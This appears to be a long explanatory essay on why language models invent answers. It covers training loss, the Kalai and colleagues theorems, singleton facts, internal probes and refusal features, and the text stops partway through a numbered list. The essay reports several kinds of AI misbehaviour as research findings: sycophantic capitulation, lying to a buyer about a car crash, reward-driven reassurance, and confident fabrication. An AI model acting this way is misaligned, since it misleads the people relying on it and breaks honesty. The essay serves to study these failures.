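# Why large language models still invent answers: fluent continuation, training reward and the effect of stronger safeguards

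## What counts as a hallucination, and the argument to be tested

PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, a genetics program that aligns many genomes with one another and builds a single graph of their variation (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024, *Building pangenome graphs*). For the paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chat assistants on 11 November 2025 what PGGB stands for, and none gave the correct answer. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude described a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund". DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". No assistant replied that it did not know or asked where the user had come across the letters.

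Assistants of this kind run on large language models, which are computer programs trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text they receive. Researchers and journalists call the models' invented answers hallucinations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which draws on evidence from before December 2025, says that the leading systems had achieved gold-medal results in mathematics competitions but could not yet avoid false statements with very high reliability.

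The usual explanation is that the first stage of training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, with no separate check on truth, and later training rewards a guess or a reassuring reply over "I don't know". Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, call a version of this explanation commonly cited. The explanation is a causal claim and could be wrong in several places. Developers have also spent years training and equipping models to invent less, so an explanation that fitted the models of 2023 might fit those of late 2026 badly.

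### What the word covers

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact without adequate support in its training or in the material it was given. The three PGGB answers meet every part of this definition. "I'm not sure, but it may be an investment fund" would also be wrong, but it would not be a hallucination, because the reader can see the doubt.

Researchers often use the word more loosely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered its survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty. Four said they had done so in their own work. The word's history partly explains the confusion. In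 language processing it first meant output that departs from a source text, and it widened to include false statements about the world as large language models spread. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps both senses, calling them "faithfulness" and "factuality" hallucination.

Five other kinds of error lie close by.

| Error | How it differs from a hallucination | Example |
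|---|---|---|
| Lie | The model has the right answer available, and an instruction or goal leads it to give a false one | A sales assistant denies that a used car has been in a crash, although the crash is in its files |
| Reasoning slip | The facts are right and the step between them is wrong | A model gives the correct start and end dates of a war, then miscounts the years between them |
| Copied falsehood | The training text itself contains the error, often many times over | A model repeats that people use only a tenth of their brains |
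| Unfaithful summary | The yardstick is the document, whatever the truth of the matter | A summary of a company's 2024 accounts adds the sales figure for 2025, which is correct but appears nowhere in them |
| Sycophancy | The user's opinion pulls the model away from a correct answer | A model names Canberra as Australia's capital, then agrees that it is Sydney when the user objects |

The distinctions are less clear than they look in the table. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) counts an answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines hallucination as the probability that a model gives a wrong answer to a simple factual question asked directly, and lying as the probability that it gives a wrong answer when it has an instruction or incentive to mislead. Both approaches depend on determining what a model "knows", which nobody can observe directly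 from outside. Kim and colleagues use behaviour as a proxy, treating the knowledge as accessible if the model gives the correct answer after some rewording that adds no hints, or some change of instructions or settings.

The original title of the essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* called these errors lies, because researchers see features related to deception become active inside a model while it invents an answer. The author dropped that title because the model has no better answer to hide, and called the errors "guesses" instead. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, classes language models as bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to the truth, whereas his liar keeps track of it in order to conceal it.

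The line between reasoning mistakes and hallucinations is unclear when a model miscounts the letters in a word. Kalai and colleagues call this a hallucination, though most people would call it a counting mistake. They trace the error to the way models represent text in chunks rather than letters.

Sycophancy is harder to separate from hallucination. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that the two are mathematically the same failure, in which the model treats something easy to observe, such as fluency or the user's agreement, as though it were accuracy or honesty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) includes a taxonomy that classifies excessive praise as "sycophancy hallucination". But merging the two would settle by definition whether pleasing the user causes invented answers, which needs to be tested.

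A reader can't tell from a single answer whether a model learned a falsehood from bad data or invented it. Asking again may help, because a learned falsehood tends to come out the same each time, while an invented one can vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the molecular target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

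The sotorasib case is also difficult because the right answer may be as much a matter of luck as the wrong one. The same problem arises in the philosophy of memory, where *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that falsity should not be part of the definition of confabulation, because the same process can produce both true and false statements. A hallucination must be false, so a count of hallucinations leaves out lucky guesses even when the same process produced them.

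### Why some authors prefer "confabulation"

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, but a language model answering a question about an acronym perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) made an early case for changing the metaphor in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* explains that confabulation is producing false memories that fill gaps, most often in people with severe memory impairment, who typically believe what they say and don't intend to deceive. That is closer to what happened with PGGB. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the word is more considerate towards people with mental illness, but notes the objection that it also likens a program to a patient.

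"Confabulation" has two conflicting technical meanings. Farquhar and colleagues use it only for arbitrary wrong answers, which change with irrelevant details, while Kim and colleagues use it only for wrong answers that persist however the question is asked. Kim and colleagues call an error that some rewording or new setting corrects a "semantic illusion", after the old puzzle in which people say that Moses took two of each animal on the ark, although they know it was Noah. The wrong sotorasib answer is therefore a confabulation under the 2024 paper's definition and a semantic illusion under the 2026 paper's, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both. More people understand "hallucination", although it is a poor metaphor.

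### How a model comes to answer

A model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". To write a reply, the system draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Engineers call this sampling and can adjust it. A low "temperature" favours the most likely tokens more strongly, "top-k" restricts the draw to the k most likely tokens, and "top-p" restricts it to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. Because the draw involves chance, two identical prompts can produce different answers, as *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) points out. Chance may alter the wording more than the outcome. When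 Kim and colleagues varied the sampling settings on Llama, a family of models from Meta, the text matched exactly only 34% of the time, while their classification of the answers agreed 85% of the time.

The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the penalty. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* illustrates the limits of such prediction with the sentence "I went out with my friend Mr. ____". A good predictor can tell that a surname comes next, but it can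 do little better than guess "Smith".

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on questions paired with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Software can often check whether an answer is right in mathematics or programming, but usually not in ordinary conversation. For conversation, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Its scores serve as the reward, and they reflect truth only as far as the people comparing the answers noticed it and cared about it.

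Abstention is a reply that declines to answer, admits ignorance or asks for missing information. A model can abstain too much. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that two countries held talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. A hallucinated answer would report a deal that cuts tariffs by 15%. A better answer would describe the talks and admit that the outcome is missing. A reply that claims uncertainty about everything would avoid inventing anything, but it would also be untruthful because it would deny what the model has learned.

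A model is calibrated if its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. DeVilling imagines a model that assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right, which is perfect calibration. If it words every answer as "The answer is X", the reader still gets 15 wrong answers with no sign that they were uncertain.

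### The argument

In these terms the common account runs as follows.

1. Pretraining rewards plausible text, whether or not it is true.
2. What the model registers about its own ignorance does not reliably stop the continuation.
3. Grading rewards guessing over abstention.
4. Human preference rewards reassurance over correction.
5. Together these produce invented answers and keep them coming.

The first premise is in one sense a plain description of pretraining, where the penalty depends only on which token came next. Evidence bears on whether the premise helps explain invented answers. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on a pretrained model's errors that applies even if its training text contains no falsehoods. The limit rises with the share of facts that the text mentions only once. The premise would explain little if pretrained models were as accurate on facts mentioned once as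 on facts repeated many times, or if they stopped inventing answers once developers removed the falsehoods from the training text.

The second premise claims that something inside the network differs when the model lacks an answer, and that this difference often fails to change the reply. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, cite findings that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions and can evaluate their own answers. A search of the networks that found no such difference on the questions where models invent answers would refute the first claim. Finding that models reliably abstain whenever the difference appears would refute the second.

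Binary grading gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and an abstention earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues report that the great majority of popular tests are graded this way. This creates an incentive to guess, but models may not respond to it. A model that still abstained when unsure after training under binary grading would count against the third premise. So would a model that still guessed just as freely after training with penalties for errors.

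DeVilling's version of the fourth premise is that the people who compare answers penalise admissions of uncertainty, and models learn "to perform knowledge without possessing it". One example is a commercial model that, in October 2024, gave the time in Tokyo to the minute and apologised once the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data. The transcript shows the behaviour but doesn't establish its cause. Records of people's actual choices would be better evidence. The premise would be doubtful if people who saw a comforting falsehood beside an unwelcome correction mostly chose the correction, or if models without any preference training proved just as reassuring.

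The conclusion could be false even if all four premises were true, because other factors might cause most invented answers. Müller and colleagues describe a rival explanation from computability theory, based on a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, whatever its developers reward. *Irresponsible Counselors* attributes invented answers to the sampling procedure as well as the training objective. If they vanished whenever a system simply took the most likely token, training would be less to blame. The claim that the incentives keep invented answers coming can be tested more directly. If it is true, changing the rewards while leaving the rest of a model alone should reduce invented answers. The claim would be wrong if the rate stayed the same, or if invented answers disappeared from models whose training still rewarded guessing.

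## Why predicting the next word produces invented facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025, an early version of their 2026 paper). On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

Pretraining can produce a model that has many dates to offer and no preference for the right one. The penalties for the separate tokens of a text add up to −log p̂(x), where x is the text and p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives it. Training lowers the average of this penalty, which engineers call the loss:

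L(p̂) = 𝔼[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

The symbol 𝔼 means the average, and p without a hat describes how often each text occurs in the source of the training data.

Suppose the training data never mention a certain person's birthday, and the model has to continue the words "was born on". If it gives all 365 dates the same probability, the penalty is log 365, or about 5.9, whatever the true date is. If it puts 90% on one date and divides the other 10% among the rest, the penalty is 0.1 when that date is right and 8.2 when it is wrong. The date is wrong 364 times out of 365, so the average penalty is also about 8.2, which makes the even spread the better prediction.

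This spread is a poor basis for writing, however, because a system that draws a date from it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Always choosing the most likely date would do no better, so the random draw isn't the cause. Admitting ignorance would avoid the error, but Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a continuation such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely if the training data contain no such retractions.

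Kalai and Vempala illustrate how predicting text differs from writing it with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is helpful when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that makes up sentences about people's lunches will almost always write falsehoods.

### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem by comparing two tasks, writing valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. They show that a model that rarely writes errors could also be used as a good judge. A calibrated model must therefore write errors where good judgement is impossible.

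A finite set of plausible texts is divided into valid texts, V, and erroneous texts, E. The training source contains only valid texts. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to E.

The judging test is half valid and half erroneous. The valid half comes from the training source, with each text as frequent as it is there. The other half consists of errors picked at random, each with the same chance. To use the model as a judge, look up the probability p̂(x) that it gives to a text and accept the text if this is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous texts. The judge's misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of the test that it gets wrong. (The letters stand for "is it valid".) Theorem 1 then states:

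err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones, so it is small when erroneous texts greatly outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model writes texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training source.

The proof treats the texts above and below the threshold separately. The judge misclassifies any erroneous text above the threshold. Each such text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

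Below the threshold, the judge wrongly rejects valid texts. Because valid texts fill only half of the test, doubling the judge's errors here gives the share of the training source that lies below the threshold. The model's probability of writing a text from this region must be within δ of that share. Few of these texts can be valid, since there are at most |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

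In the unseen birthday example, the bound is very close to the true error rate. One date is valid and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, and the true rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.7%.

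How much the theorem implies about real models depends on δ. Suppose a model writes texts above the threshold 60% of the time, although they make up only 50% of the training source. Scaling down the probabilities of all those texts by the same factor would reduce the loss, so further training could easily improve the model. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss under this rescaling, and training drives such slopes towards zero.

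Measurements of related kinds of calibration fit this reasoning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When answering directly, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, and size made little difference. Post-training could spoil this calibration, as could letting a model reason before answering a mathematics question.

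The theorem applies whether or not a model produces words one at a time. Any set of probabilities for whole texts can be rewritten as probabilities for each next word, and the reverse. Kalai and colleagues therefore trace the errors to fitting the distribution of text in general, so "next-word prediction" is a convenient but slightly too narrow name for the cause. A system that produced whole paragraphs in one step would face the same limit if its developers trained it to match the same data.

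### Facts that appear only once

A developer can't list the facts missing from the training data but can estimate how many there are. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species that appear only once in the catch. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is then about 200 in 1,000. Alan Turing devised this estimate of the "missing mass", and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

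Kalai and colleagues apply it to questions with arbitrary answers, such as birthdays, where no pattern links one answer to another. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. If 20% of the examples are one-off birthdays, then about 20% of further examples from the same source will give birthdays that the model has never met. Theorem 3 states that, with at least 99% probability, any training method produces a model for which

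err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and ln is the natural logarithm. In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues prove this by imagining that someone picks the right answer to each unseen question only after training has finished. The delay changes nothing, because training did not depend on those answers, but it makes clear that the judge from Theorem 1 will, on average, misjudge half of the test cases on these questions. Doubling that half gives the missing mass.

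The third term allows for bad luck in the sampling and matters a lot when N is small. The table assumes a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration.

| Training examples (N) | Sampling correction | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Error rate that a calibrated model can keep to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
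| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |

With a million examples, the minimum error rate that the theorem guarantees is well under half the 20% that the simple version suggests. With a hundred million, it is close to 20%. The guarantee is weaker at smaller N because the proof is conservative, so it gives no reason to expect fewer errors.

The last column comes from a training method that Kalai and colleagues construct to show that the bound can't be much higher. The method memorises every answer in the training data. For an unseen question, it abstains as often as the training source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. This also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem. Writers say it when they themselves don't know something, and a calibrated model copies how often they do so, but the writers had no way of knowing what the model wouldn't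 know.

Theorem 3 extends the result of Kalai and Vempala, which covered neither questions nor abstentions. For a confidence of 99%, they showed that

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts/possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. Their bound works well for facts with an enormous number of false alternatives, such as who ate what and where. For birthdays, with one fact to 364 falsehoods, the third term comes to 82 percentage points and no guarantee remains. The equivalent term in the newer theorem is about half a point.

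Even a corpus that covers most of the web can contain facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala argue that in many natural collections a constant share of the items appears once, however large the collection grows. Minutes of public meetings are full of unremarkable details that nobody repeats, and some obituaries appear in a single place. Developers also delete duplicate documents before training, which may leave repeated facts appearing only once.

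### Experiments on repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item from the previous one alone. They trained these models on 10,000 true records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Because every training record was true, false training data can't explain this increase.

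They then fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on sets of made-up biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, models trained on more repetitive data invented less. In both experiments the number of training examples stayed the same, so the more repetitive sets also contained fewer different facts to learn, which may account for part of the effect.

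The theorems also imply that a model can hallucinate less if it becomes less calibrated. Miao and Kearns tested this by training the smaller T5 model on biographies with a singleton rate of about 28% and repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Miscalibration rose, and hallucination fell by roughly 40%. The model's error rate in completing prompts such as a name followed by "birthday is" stayed about the same as before the repetition. Under ordinary training, that error rate kept falling slowly while hallucination stayed high.

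Results from the GPT-2 models are less consistent. Late repetition made them hallucinate more, and early repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages made little or no difference in any of the four models. Repetition also changes how often a model meets each fact, so the experiment doesn't isolate calibration as the cause. Miao and Kearns reported that the strength of the relationship varied with model type, model size and data, and they treated the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effects. It predicted that direction well for singletons but less well for calibration.

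### Errors that the singleton rate misses

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Other assistants gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and reliably reached the right answer, 1. The singleton rate doesn't explain this mistake, because spelling is not an arbitrary fact.

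Theorem 1 still covers such cases, because it applies regardless of why judging is hard. A trigram model, an older kind of program, chooses each word based only on the previous two. In both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the previous two words are "out of", so the model can't match "her mind" and "his mind" to the right sentence. If the two openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. More training data would help with a missing birthday, but even unlimited data wouldn't fix this error, which requires a better model.

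Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. They were among the most notorious early hallucinations, and lawyers received a $5,000 fine for submitting research that contained made-up court cases. But authors and publishers want people to find their work, so a typical article is listed on its author's web page, in a curriculum vitae, in several indexes and in the reference lists of other articles. Its title should therefore rarely appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason a model must invent references. Yet ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave the wrong title and year for Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

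Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training data. That is plausible, and Theorem 1 allows for it, but they don't estimate how many errors it should cause. The theory predicts an error rate for birthdays from a simple count, but it only classifies errors in references after they occur.

The count also excludes other causes. A model may repeat errors in its training data. It may answer an unusual question, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, as if it were a more familiar one. It may also lack the computing power for a task, such as decrypting a message without the key.

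### What the proofs rule out

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound applies to calibrated models, and the simplest uncalibrated model answers "I don't know" to everything. It makes no errors, which the theorem permits because the model's miscalibration, δ, is large. It constantly gives a reply that appears only occasionally in the training source. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful example, a program with a database and a calculator. It answers a fixed list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, works out sums such as 3 + 8, and otherwise says that it doesn't know. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models that have had no further training.

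Giving up calibration isn't enough to stop a model from inventing facts. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, consider any model, calibrated or not, that gives some probability to statements outside its training data. They assume that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If at most K of the |U| unseen statements are true, the chance that the model gives some probability to a falsehood is at least 1 − K/|U|. A model that spreads its probability widely will cover mostly falsehoods, because they far outnumber true statements. One that concentrates on a few statements has no way to pick the true ones. A larger corpus doesn't help as long as the model still gives probability to statements outside it.

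The argument so far assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for science, where known results make some new ideas much more promising than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that under this assumption a model would have almost no chance of discovering anything. Yet language models have contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The paper therefore adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If each statement on the frontier has a one-in-five chance of being true, a model that generates such statements can expect one discovery for every four falsehoods.

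They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. The right answers came from data published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries. Together with Miao and Kearns's results, this suggests that repeating facts to suppress hallucination could also reduce discoveries, although nobody has measured both effects in the same model. The singleton rate therefore indicates how often a calibrated model goes beyond its data, but not how often it is wrong when it does, which depends on the subject matter.

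Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a different argument to reach the much broader conclusion that all language models hallucinate. They treat a model as a computer program that answers every input, and they say it hallucinates if, however long it is trained, it answers at least one input incorrectly. Their proof uses diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and then number all possible questions. They define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong.

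A small change to the proof makes each model fail on infinitely many questions. The correct answer to each question is now defined to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Model 50 is then wrong on question 50 and every later question. The proof makes no assumptions about architecture, training method or prompt, so changing them cannot prevent these failures.

The difficulty is that the "correct answers" in the proof form a function built to contradict the models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) acknowledges this when it names the premise that someone can define the truth from outside the list of models. The proof doesn't show that birthdays, drug targets or the meaning of PGGB behave like that function. A finite table could hold all the birthdays in the world, and looking one up is easy. Xu and colleagues say that their result doesn't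 account for hallucinations on problems a model can compute. The result matters more in practice for tasks that no fast program can complete, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, since the list has 2ⁿ entries.

The proof also doesn't establish how often a model will fail. A model could fail on infinitely many questions that nobody asks, such as all those longer than a million pages. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a slightly stronger version, in which every language model gets infinitely many inputs wrong when judged against the same set of correct answers, but argues that such failures can still be made statistically negligible.

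The three proofs treat the program with the database and calculator differently. Under Kalai and colleagues' bound, it can be free of errors because it is not calibrated. Under Das and Srivastava's result, it can also be free of errors if it never states anything that its corpus doesn't contain. Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, however, it hallucinates whenever it says "I don't know" to a question that has an answer, because its reply doesn't match the correct one. They are more lenient in their discussion, where they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also state that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside sources such as a search engine, because those sources give it information about the truth beyond its training examples.

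Only the statistical arguments help explain why a model would make up a birthday. They support the first premise of the common account for pretrained models and for arbitrary facts that the training data rarely repeat. They don't predict how often a finished assistant will invent facts, because post-training changes calibration. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but noticeably less so after reinforcement learning.

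An assistant could in principle use that freedom to answer only the questions whose answers it has learned and abstain on the rest. This is trivial for the database program, which can check whether an entry exists. A neural network spreads what it has learned across billions of weights and has no list of entries to check, so it needs some other sign that an answer is missing.

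## Why a model's own signs of ignorance fail to stop the answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, Claude's developer, tested whether language models can tell when they lack an answer. They had models propose answers to questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was correct. They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would know the answer. The models did well at both, but their predictions from the question alone were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

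People who ask for a birthday don't usually ask how likely the answer is to be right, so a model's ability to estimate this may go unused. That ability also depends on how the question is worded. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but said it didn't know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?". On another question, the model said it didn't know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when first asked whether it knew. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, whether it was sure it knew various athletes, films, cities and songs. The model leaned towards "yes" even for those it knew nothing about.

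A model's reports about itself are therefore weak evidence for the second premise of the common account, that the network detects that it lacks an answer but often replies anyway. Better evidence comes from inside the network.

### What the internal signals track

For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called its internal state, and updates it layer by layer before predicting the next token. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers to predict something about the model, such as whether its next answer will be wrong. Researchers often measure a probe's accuracy by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

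Researchers can also use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the internal state down into "features", patterns that tend to become active for one recognisable kind of text. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones (AUROC 0.73). They left out questions that the model declined to answer, so the feature was picking up errors that the model went on to make. On ordinary web text, the same feature responded to statements that something was unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

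A probe can score well without revealing anything about the model. If a model's training data end in 2023, it will get most questions about 2025 wrong, and a classifier given only the year in the question can predict those errors. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) therefore compared probes with classifiers given only the question's text, subject and expected difficulty. On 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, a probe of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, predicted correct answers only 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers, a difference within the noise.

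On PopQA, a public set of factual questions, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the text-based classifiers by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Size doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and its probe led by only 5.8 points. Kazei suggests post-training as the cause. Meta trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they had been answering confidently and wrongly. This is a plausible guess, but it rests on very few model families, and nobody has tested it by adding or removing that training.

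Even a signal from the model itself may not indicate whether its answer is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They blocked the connections through which the person's name influences the next word and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted. A large shift meant the answer depended on what the model had learned about that name.

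Some wrong answers depended on the name as heavily as correct answers did. The paper calls these "associated hallucinations". For example, a model that says Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a strong association between him and the city, although he was born in Honolulu. The paper calls the other wrong answers "unassociated", as when a model that has no information about Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

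Probes distinguished unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but the scores fell to between 0.58 and 0.69 for associated hallucinations. The probability the model assigned to its own answer distinguished associated hallucinations no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by the flow of information from the name, so a probe that uses this flow was bound to do worse on one group. But probes of the name's representation and of the final token showed the same drop.

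The difference matters most for well-known subjects. For subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations. For those with the most, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated hallucinations and 14% were associated ones. Probes mostly miss associated hallucinations, which made up almost three in ten errors about these popular subjects. When Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse, it learned to refuse questions that led to unassociated hallucinations much more reliably than questions that led to associated ones.

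A model's signs of its own ignorance are clearest when the subject is obscure. Its internal state reflects whether it is recalling something about the subject, which helps when there is nothing to recall but gives much less warning when it recalls the wrong thing.

### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Ferrando and colleagues found features in Gemma 2 that respond to whether a name is familiar. They classed a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. Both did so in all four categories. Misspelling Michael Jordan as "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature, as did changing the film title *12 Angry Men* to *20 Angry Men*.

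To test whether these features affect what the model writes, the researchers put 100 questions about unknown subjects to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and changed its internal state as it read them. Strengthening the unknown-name feature raised refusals to almost 100%. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce that feature. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

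The unknown-name feature also interfered with recall. Normally, components called attention heads carry facts from the name to the place where the answer begins. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the person. The researchers had found the feature in the base model, before any chat training, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal. But their interventions were strong, about twice the size of the model's internal state, so they show what the feature can do more clearly than what it does in ordinary use.

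*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The method, described in a companion paper (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), replaces parts of the network with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. Researchers can then graph the features that led to a particular token.

One example is Michael Batkin, a name Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't recognise. When the model simply continues the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball". When a user asks it, as an assistant, which sport he plays, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. The graphs suggest the following steps.

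1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
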